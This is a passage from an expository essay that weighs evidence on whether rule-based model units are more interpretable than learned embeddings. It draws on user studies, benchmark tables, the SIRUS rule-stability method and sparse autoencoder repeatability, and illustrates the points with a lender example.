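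In an experiment on whether people find short rules more plausible, online participants saw pairs of rules, usually covering about the same number of cases. They said which rule they found more plausible and how strong their preference was. For the main test of length, 258 people made 1,002 judgments of 158 pairs. The table shows the rank correlation between the difference in length and the preference. A positive value means people tended to prefer longer rules.

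| Subject of the rules | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.37 | < 0.001 |

People showed no sign of preferring short rules, and on two subjects they preferred longer ones. But longer rules can be harder to use. In the mushroom data, one learned rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and all 2,160 foul-smelling mushrooms are poisonous. Another rule covers 2,192 mushrooms, also without error, but requires a white veil, close gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The longer rule describes a poisonous mushroom more fully, but a person applying it could make a mistake on any of five features instead of one.

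Some of the preference came from misreading "and". In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" can mean everyone in either group, so a participant might think an extra condition makes a rule cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with new participants and added screening questions in which one rule had conditions that could not all be true. Among those who passed, the correlation for cities disappeared (−0.03), and the one for mushrooms fell to 0.28.

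The share of people who failed the screening is just as relevant to rule-like units. It rose from 11% to 31% for the rules about cities and from 13% to 44% for those about mushrooms. Some of these people may have missed the contradiction. Even so, a bank's customers may not read "missed payments > 2 AND savings < 1,000" as a logician would.

Adding detail can make a statement more convincing even when the meaning of "and" is clear. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". The first option can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Likewise, adding "rents a home" to the lender's rule can't increase the number of applicants it covers,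 though it may make the typical defaulter easier to imagine.

People also pay little attention to how much data supports a rule. In another test, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. Their preferences correlated with the rules' accuracy (0.24) but not with the number of films covered (−0.08). A rule like the Boston one that covers only five neighbourhoods could therefore seem as convincing as one that covers a quarter of the city.

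People's prior knowledge can change which models they prefer. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson in which students compared pairs of trees and rule sets. The students judged larger models easier to understand on data about labour relations, which they were expected to know something about, but preferred smaller ones for prescribing contact lenses. Fürnkranz and colleagues report 100 students, while Piltaver and colleagues report 50 and summarise the overall result as favouring simpler models. The students gave opinions and did not have to use the models.

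Experts can find a weighted sum more convincing than a rule. In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, which Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe, doctors rejected rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which showed a weight for every variable and grouped the variables by whether they supported or opposed the conclusion.

### An implausible rule that was useful

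A lender that wants to find mistakes in its model needs to see implausible rules. In the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their diabetes forest, patients over 50 with high cholesterol counted as low risk if they had any of several other diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. A physician told the researchers that none of these diagnoses had a known link to diabetes. The likely explanation was that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may also have advised them on reducing their risk of diabetes.

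The data supported this explanation. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no earlier doctor's visit had a higher risk than those with one. The forest had learned a real pattern, but a clinic that relied on it might withhold preventive care from people just because they had a nail infection.

Ranking variables by their overall importance to the forest would not have revealed the problem, because none of these diagnoses was in the top 40. These diagnoses mattered only for older patients with high cholesterol, and the tree showed this because its paths combine conditions. This is a good argument for conjunctions, but it is based on one case and one physician. Nobody tested whether doctors find more such errors with a tree than with a well-presented embedding.

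### Branching tests against weighted sums

The experiment closest to premise 4 used photographs of birds. In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, Mutahar and Miller (2022) started from a deep network that identifies bird species. An existing method, ICE, splits the network's activations into learned concepts, illustrates them with sample images, and predicts the network's answer from a weighted sum of the concepts. Mutahar and Miller replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree and called the result TreeICE.

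The researchers recruited participants online and kept 70 of 102 responses, 35 for each method, after removing incomplete and very fast ones. After three practice examples, each person saw six photographs with explanations and predicted which of four species the network would choose.

| Measure | Decision tree | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the network's answer | 74.7% | 62.8% |
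| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Agreement between the explanation and the network | 78.7% | 88.9% |

On average, people got about 4.5 of the six photographs right with the tree and 3.8 with the weighted sum. The reported p-value of 0.02 comes from a one-sided test of whether the tree did better. A two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would give about 0.045, so the evidence is fairly weak. Response times did not differ significantly.

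The tree was easier to follow than the weighted sum but matched the network less closely. Averaged over the settings that Mutahar and Miller tried, the tree disagreed with the network on about one photograph in five, compared with one in nine for the weighted sum. The comparison therefore does not show that people do better with trees when both explanations are equally faithful to the network.

The two explanations were also laid out differently. The tree showed all four species in one diagram, while the weighted sum had a separate panel of concepts, similarity scores and weights for each species, so participants had to work through four panels and compare the results. Some of the tree's advantage may have come from its layout, as in the experiments with tables and columns.

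Both groups used the same learned concepts, and only the way of combining them differed. Most importantly for premise 4, neither group saw rule-like units defined in the original inputs. Even with the weighted sum, people did far better than the 25% expected from guessing among four species. They may have used the concepts as intended, or they may have just matched the photograph to the sample images.

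Participants' ratings were a poor guide to their performance. Those with the weighted sum got more than a third of their answers wrong but rated their understanding at 4.2 out of 5, which was not statistically different from the tree group's rating. In the experiment with aligned columns, readers became slightly more confident but not much more accurate.

### An equation rewritten as a rule

A recent survey compared weighted combinations with rules that use the same variables. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with a single equation that multiplies the input variables together, each raised to a power. After they dropped the least important variables, their fraud model was proportional to

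(IP address count)^0.56 × (device count)^0.27 × (sex)^0.01 × (purchase value)^−0.01

The counts are the numbers of accounts that share an IP address or a device. The logarithm of such a product is a weighted sum, with the powers as weights, so this equation behaves much like an embedding unit with four inputs. Lumadjeng and colleagues rewrote it in three simpler forms:

- A *directional rule* lists whether each variable should be high or low. Behind the wording, it multiplies the same variables but gives them all equal strength.
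- A *scorecard* gives points for each yes/no condition and flags cases above a total.
- A *tally* counts the conditions without weights. In the fraud model, all four had to be true, which makes it an ordinary conjunction.

The researchers did the same for a loan-default model with seven variables, and showed all the forms to 36 people. For every form, including the equation, between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. But people only had to identify the direction of one effect, not work out a complete prediction.

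People rated all three simpler forms as easier to understand than the equation. Which form they preferred for practical use depended on their profession. The 14 respondents with a finance or risk background chose the directional rule 57% of the time and the equation 14% of the time. The 20 AI researchers chose a scorecard or tally 72% of the time and the equation 10% of the time.

The next table shows how well each form ranked defaults and frauds ahead of other cases. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.10 for loans and 0.09 for fraud.

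| Form | Loan default | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.639 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.333 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.291 |

Respondents did not see these scores. A lender that switched from the equation to the tally because people found it easier would lose most of the model's ability to find defaults. The conversions were quick, with most cut-offs at the median, so rules trained from the start might do much better.

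The directional rule for fraud shows the risk of judging interpretability from wording. It reads like a conjunction, with fraud expected when certain variables are high and another is low. But "high" has no cut-off, and a very high value on one variable can make up for a low value on another, as in the lender's embedding unit. A reader could easily confuse the directional rule with the tally, although the directional rule's score on fraud is more than twice as high. Finance professionals may therefore have preferred a weighted combination because its description sounds like a rule.

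### The missing direct comparison

None of these experiments gave people rule-like units and embedding units from equally accurate models. Wang's models were about equally accurate, but all were made of rules. The bird experiment compared a tree with a weighted sum, but the two differed in faithfulness and used the same learned concepts.

Researchers have practical reasons to compare one rule format with another. Those who develop a rule-based method usually want to show that it improves on rival rule-based methods. Fair questions are also easier to write when the formats are similar. The answer to a question about a rule list might be "patients over 41 with high cholesterol", but a weighted sum in which every variable affects every patient may have no equivalent answer. Embedding units also have no standard presentation. A researcher could show their weights, a short description or a set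 of examples, and people might do well with one and badly with another.

A direct test could start with the lender's records. Researchers would train one model with rule-like units and another with embedding units, limiting every unit to three variables and giving both models the same kind of output layer. They would adjust the models until both had the same error on new applicants. Each participant would see one model, predict its decisions, find changes that would reverse them, and look for a planted mistake.

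A third model would help explain any difference. Its units would be on or off, like rules, but each condition would be a weighted sum, as in LLTBoost. If people did as well with these units as with conjunctions, the benefit would come from the units having only two values, and AND would add little.

The bird experiment gives an idea of how many people such a test would need. Individual scores there had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference between two groups, the usual formula gives

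n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (24/12)² ≈ 63 people per group

Mutahar and Miller had 35 per group. Detecting a 6-point difference would take about 250.

One more group should see the applicants but no explanation, to measure how much people can guess from common sense. Most people would expect someone with many missed payments to be refused a loan, even without reading the lender's rule.

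## Accuracy, repeatability and the variables the rules are written in

A lender could always get a readable model by accepting worse predictions. Premise 5 is that rule-like units remain more interpretable than learned embeddings at equal accuracy, after retraining, and whatever the input variables are.

### Accuracy on 13 data sets

Wang and colleagues compared the Rule-based Representation Learner with 11 other methods on 13 public data sets. They report macro F1, the unweighted mean of the per-class F1 scores. The table shows five of the 12 methods. The last row gives each method's average rank among all 12, where 1 would mean the best score on every data set.

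| Data set | Rule-based Representation Learner | Decision tree (C4.5) | Logistic regression | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 80.72 | 77.77 | 78.43 | 73.55 | 80.64 |
| Bank marketing | 76.32 | 71.24 | 69.81 | 72.40 | 74.71 |
| Banknotes | 100.00 | 98.45 | 98.82 | 100.00 | 99.55 |
| Chess endgame | 78.83 | 79.90 | 33.06 | 77.85 | 80.66 |
| Connect-4 | 71.23 | 61.66 | 49.87 | 64.55 | 70.65 |
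| Letter recognition | 96.15 | 88.20 | 72.05 | 92.34 | 96.38 |
| Telescope signals | 86.33 | 82.44 | 75.72 | 83.07 | 86.69 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100.00 | 91.70 | 98.12 | 98.26 | 99.89 |
| Wine | 98.23 | 95.48 | 95.16 | 76.07 | 97.78 |
| Phone-sensor activity | 98.17 | 94.24 | 98.47 | 98.27 | 99.38 |
| Dota 2 matches | 60.12 | 52.08 | 59.34 | 59.46 | 58.53 |
| Facebook pages | 90.27 | 80.76 | 88.62 | 89.43 | 88.90 |
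| Clothing images | 89.01 | 80.49 | 84.53 | 89.36 | 89.82 |
| Average rank | 2.77 | 8.23 | 7.92 | 5.77 | 2.69 |

The Rule-based Representation Learner scored almost as high as XGBoost and much higher than the single decision tree. It also scored higher than the neural network, whose hidden units are embedding units, on ten of the 13 data sets.

The neural network could probably have done better. Its score of 76.07 on wine, where plain logistic regression reached 95.16, suggests that training went wrong. Wang and colleagues tried more learning rates for the network in their 2023 paper, and its score on Adult rose to 79.60, less than a point below their own model's. Their updated model had an average rank of 2.50 on 14 data sets, compared with 3.50 for XGBoost and 5.57 for SAINT, a more elaborate neural network designed for tables. They do not claim that their model is significantly more accurate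 than XGBoost. The results suggest that, on tables of data, a model with rule-like hidden units can predict at least as well as one that uses embeddings.

Researchers who develop a method may tune it more carefully than its rivals, so independent comparisons are valuable. The benchmark by Billa and colleagues compared seven interpretable methods on 79 classification data sets, though it did not include the Rule-based Representation Learner. No method was consistently best, and measurable properties of the data did not reliably predict which would be. On 137 data sets with numerical outcomes, the ranking was clear, with Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, at the top. Neither method uses conjunctions as its units, so a lender that wants an accurate, interpretable model has alternatives to rules.

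### One model, two F1 scores

F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable. Suppose 240 of the lender's 1,000 applicants default, and a model flags 220 people, 160 of them correctly. The F1 score for defaulters is 2 × 160 / (240 + 220), or 0.70. For the applicants who repay, it is 2 × 700 / (760 + 780), or 0.91. The macro score is the average of the two, 0.80. One paper could report this model's F1 score as 0.70, using the score for defaulters, and another could report it as 0.80, using the macro score.

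In the comparison by Perreault and colleagues, the Rule-based Representation Learner scored 80.31 on the Adult data, ten points more than XGBoost. When Wang and colleagues used macro scores for both, the difference was less than 0.1. The ten-point gap probably arose because the Rule-based Representation Learner's score was a macro average, while XGBoost's covered only the smaller class. About a quarter of the people in the data belong to that class, so this mismatch would produce a gap of roughly ten points. Different versions of the Rule-based Representation Learner cannot explain the gap, because the 2021 and 2023 papers report similar scores of 80.72 and 80.42. If the Neural Logic Network's score of 65.38 also covers only the smaller class, its macro score would be around 77, and most of its apparent disadvantage would disappear.

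### The price of a short model

Wang and colleagues measure a model's size by counting its edges, the connections between units that remain in the finished network, because several rules can share a part. The earlier formula with ten pairs, "(a₁ OR a₂) AND (a₃ OR a₄) AND …", needs 30 edges, 20 into its OR units and ten into its AND unit. The same formula written as an OR of ANDs has 10,240 conditions. A model with few edges is therefore short to read only if the reader can treat each intermediate unit as a defined term.

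They varied the number of layers, the number of units and the penalty on weights, and plotted F1 against the number of edges. At a similar size, their model generally scored higher than the other rule-based methods. But a weaker penalty left many rules with small weights, which made the model more accurate and harder to read. The accuracy in the large table may therefore come from models with too many rules to read easily. On Adult, the version Perreault and colleagues trained had nearly 3,000 rules.

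Sometimes a short model loses no accuracy. The complete six-rule model for Alzheimer's disease had an F1 score of 0.87, while no method averaged more than 0.85 in cross-validation on the same data.

*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) reports a broader test on 19 data sets and limits the list to 25 rules, on the view that a longer one is unreadable. The table compares the method with RuleFit and a random forest on six of those data sets. The error is 1 minus the AUROC, so lower is better.

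| Data set | SIRUS: rules | SIRUS: error | RuleFit: rules | RuleFit: error | Random forest: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (Statlog) | 16 | 0.10 | 22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| German credit | 20 | 0.25 | 33 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Titanic survival | 6 | 0.17 | 19 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Spam | 21 | 0.07 | 68 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sonar | 19 | 0.20 | 32 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Wilt (diseased trees) | 24 | 0.11 | 31 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

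A short rule list matches the forest on heart disease and does slightly worse on credit. On spam it makes about seven times as many ranking errors as the forest, and RuleFit removes most of those errors by using three times as many rules. The average error over all 19 data sets was 0.09 for the forest, 0.11 for RuleFit, 0.13 for SIRUS and 0.19 for a single decision tree.

### Why a tree's paths change

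When a tree-growing program chooses the root's test, the best two candidates may be almost tied. Suppose that "missed payments > 2" misclassifies 150 of the lender's past borrowers and "savings < 1,000" misclassifies 152. The program picks missed payments. If the lender then removes 20 borrowers, including one that the first test misclassified and five that the second did, the counts become 149 and 147, and the program picks savings instead.

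The new root affects the whole tree, because every path includes the root's test. The rule "missed payments > 2 AND savings < 1,000" can still appear, since the order of the conditions doesn't matter. But "missed payments ≤ 2 AND income < 1,500" can't reappear without an added condition on savings. Bénard and colleagues cite the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that removing 2% or 3% of the training data can produce quite a different tree.

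Cut-offs are even less stable. A tree usually places a cut-off halfway between the values of two neighbouring cases, so the limit of 1,000 might come from borrowers with savings of 996 and 1,004. Removing either borrower from the sample would move the limit. If a variable is continuous, two trees grown from independent samples have no chance of choosing exactly the same cut-off.

### Keeping only the paths that recur

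SIRUS uses this instability to decide which rules to trust. It has five steps:

1. For each numerical variable, allow only the nine cut-offs that divide the training cases into ten equal groups.
2. Grow a random forest with these cut-offs, usually with about ten times as many trees as normal.
3. For each path, calculate the share of the trees that contain it, and keep the path if this share is above a threshold p₀.
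4. Remove any rule whose output is a weighted sum of the outputs of more frequent rules.
5. Average the outputs of the remaining rules to make a prediction.

The threshold p₀ can be quite low. On data from a semiconductor factory, the best value was 0.04, so a path had to occur in only one tree in 25.

To measure stability, Bénard and colleagues compare the lists of rules, A and B, from two fits:

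stability = 2 × (number of rules in both lists) / (rules in A + rules in B)

If the lender gets ten rules this quarter and eight the next, with six in common, the stability is twice the six shared rules divided by the total of 18, or 0.67. Average stability over the 19 data sets was 0.73 for SIRUS, 0.51 for single trees and 0.32 for RuleFit. On German credit, SIRUS scored 0.66 and RuleFit 0.24. These figures overstate the stability of the older methods, because Bénard and colleagues gave them the same restricted cut-offs for this test. RuleFit can produce quite different lists even from two runs on identical data, because it grows its trees at random.

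A stability of 0.73 means that a typical SIRUS list of 16 rules would lose about four when the lender refitted it. The test was also fairly mild, because it used ten-fold cross-validation, in which any two models share eight-ninths of their training data. Next quarter's borrowers might differ more. Bénard and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the list converges to one fixed set of rules as the data grow. But the proof assumes that all the data come from the same population, which an economic downturn could change. *SIRUS* covers yes-or-no outcomes, and *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends the method to numerical ones.

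SIRUS averages the outputs of its rules, so it has no output weights to interpret. Bénard and colleagues found that fitting a weight for each rule hardly improved accuracy and could make the list much less stable. But averaging makes the individual rules misleading in another way. Their model of survival on the Titanic has seven rules, one of which gives women in first or second class a 95% chance of surviving. For a woman travelling alone in first class on an expensive ticket, the seven outputs are 74%, 56%, 95%, 50%, 35%, 64% and 72%, so the model predicts 64%. Averaging does little harm to the model's AUROC, which depends only on the order of the predictions, but a reader who took the 95% rule as the model's prediction for her would overestimate it by 31 percentage points.

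### Sparse autoencoder features across training runs

Retraining is also a problem for learned embeddings. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders several times on each of ten language models, using different random starting weights each time. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in another run. Depending on the model, 44% to 68% of features were shared.

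The most important features were often less repeatable than others. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's predictions worsened without them. In five of the ten models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for 50 features chosen at random.

They trace this to a single direction that contains most of the variance in the activations, the first principal component. Suppose the network's activations include a signal of size 12 along the direction (1, 0, 0). One feature with that direction can represent it with an activation of 12. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of 10, can represent it equally well:

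10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (12, 0, 0)

Another run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), whose cosine with the first pair is only 0.36. Removing one feature from a pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which damages the language model's predictions and makes the removed feature look important. Limiting only the number of active features does little to favour one solution over another. An L1 penalty favours the single feature because its total activation is 12, compared with 20 for a pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%.

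In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised sharing among the top 50 features to between 73% and 99.5%, but the rate across all features was still between 44% and 68%. The dominant direction is well defined, so the principal component was more repeatable than the sparse features that were meant to improve on it.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens (pieces of text) with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched a feature in the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. In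 one loosely matched pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to words about medicine, especially cancer, while the reference feature responded to mathematical expressions and code.

None of these percentages shows whether rules or sparse features are more repeatable. SIRUS counts two rules as the same only if their variables, cut-offs and directions all match, so "savings < 1,000" and "savings < 1,200" are different rules even if they separate almost the same people. The cosine test accepts approximate matches. Delisle and Tan also kept the training data fixed and changed only the random start. Still, RuleFit's average of 0.32 shows that a rule-like form does not make a unit repeatable. SIRUS is more stable because it selects rules by how often they recur.

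### What a vanishing rule describes

Suppose the lender's current model contains the rule "missed payments > 2 AND savings < 1,000", and next quarter's equally accurate model contains "missed payments > 2 AND income < 1,500" instead. Low savings and low income often go together, so the two rules can apply to many of the same people. Each rule exactly describes a unit in its own model. If the lender refuses an applicant this quarter, it can truthfully cite savings, and the applicant can check the reason.

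The lender would have weaker grounds for concluding that low savings, rather than low income, lead people to default, because leaving out a few borrowers could have reversed that conclusion. A rule that recurs across many samples is better evidence of a pattern in the data, but not of a cause. For example, the diabetes rule about fungal nail infections might well recur in every sample, because it reflected a real pattern in the records.

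### Rules over pixels

Even a stable list of rules can be unreadable if the reader doesn't know what its variables mean. In the semiconductor data, SIRUS reduced 590 sensor measurements to six rules that ranked products almost as well as a random forest. One of them gives a failure rate of 4% if "V60 < 5.51" and 17% otherwise. Only an engineer who can find out what V60 measures could learn something useful about the production line from this rule.

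Looking up the variable doesn't help with images. On Fashion-MNIST, a data set of greyscale clothing pictures with 784 pixels each, the Rule-based Representation Learner scored 89.01, close to the neural network's 89.36. But its rules each have about 35 conditions on the brightness of individual pixels, so they have the same problem as the earlier two-pixel rule. The conditions also refer to fixed positions, so moving a shirt two pixels to the left could switch a rule off. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that turning a picture into a list of pixels can lose spatial information.

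To make these rules easier to understand, a picture for each class combines the ten with the highest weights. Black and white areas show where the rules require dark or light pixels, and grey areas have no requirement. The pictures suggest that the model distinguishes T-shirts from pullovers by their sleeves. They are a useful summary, but reading them takes the same kind of visual inspection that people use for the weights of embedding units. Because each picture merges ten rules, a reader can't use it to work out whether any particular rule is on.

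### Trees over learned features

A natural remedy is to have a neural network turn the pixels into better features and then apply rules to those. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán did this for the same clothing images in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*. They kept the early layers of a convolutional network, which detect patterns in small regions of an image and produce 400 activations, and replaced the rest of the network with a decision tree.

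The tree has only 12 leaves for ten kinds of clothing, and its error on new images was 11.7%, about one percentage point higher than the original network's. But each test is a weighted sum of activations, with 122 at the root and 193 in the test that separates coats from shirts. An image of a sneaker goes through only four tests to reach a leaf, but they use 122 + 143 + 148 + 32 = 445 weighted activations, some of them counted more than once.

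They also grew trees in which each test used a single activation, so that every path was an ordinary conjunction. The best of these trees had an error of 21.8% and 4,400 nodes. On these learned features, ordinary rules were therefore less accurate and much longer.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán write that it is difficult to understand precisely what a neural feature means, but they could work out which part of the image each activation depends on. The test that separates sneakers from bags concentrates on an area near the top left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. The network had misclassified one oddly shaped bag as a shoe. When they drew in the missing corner, both the network and the tree classified it correctly. This is good evidence that they had understood something about that test, but they did so by studying the learned features and used the tree only to find where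 to look.

In XNNTab and the bird experiment, a readable structure is also built on learned features, so a reader who wants to know why a feature is active has to interpret an embedding. If the feature's label is wrong, a short rule that contains it will be wrong in the same way.

The case for rule-like units is therefore strongest for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as missed payments, age or a standard blood test, and whose outcomes depend on a modest number of combinations and cut-offs. Loan applications and many medical records fit this description. The case is weaker for tables of anonymous or heavily processed measurements, and for relationships like the balance scales, which a weighted sum or a formula describes more naturally. A conjunction of inputs from raw images, sound or sensor signals isn't readable, because each input means too little on its own.
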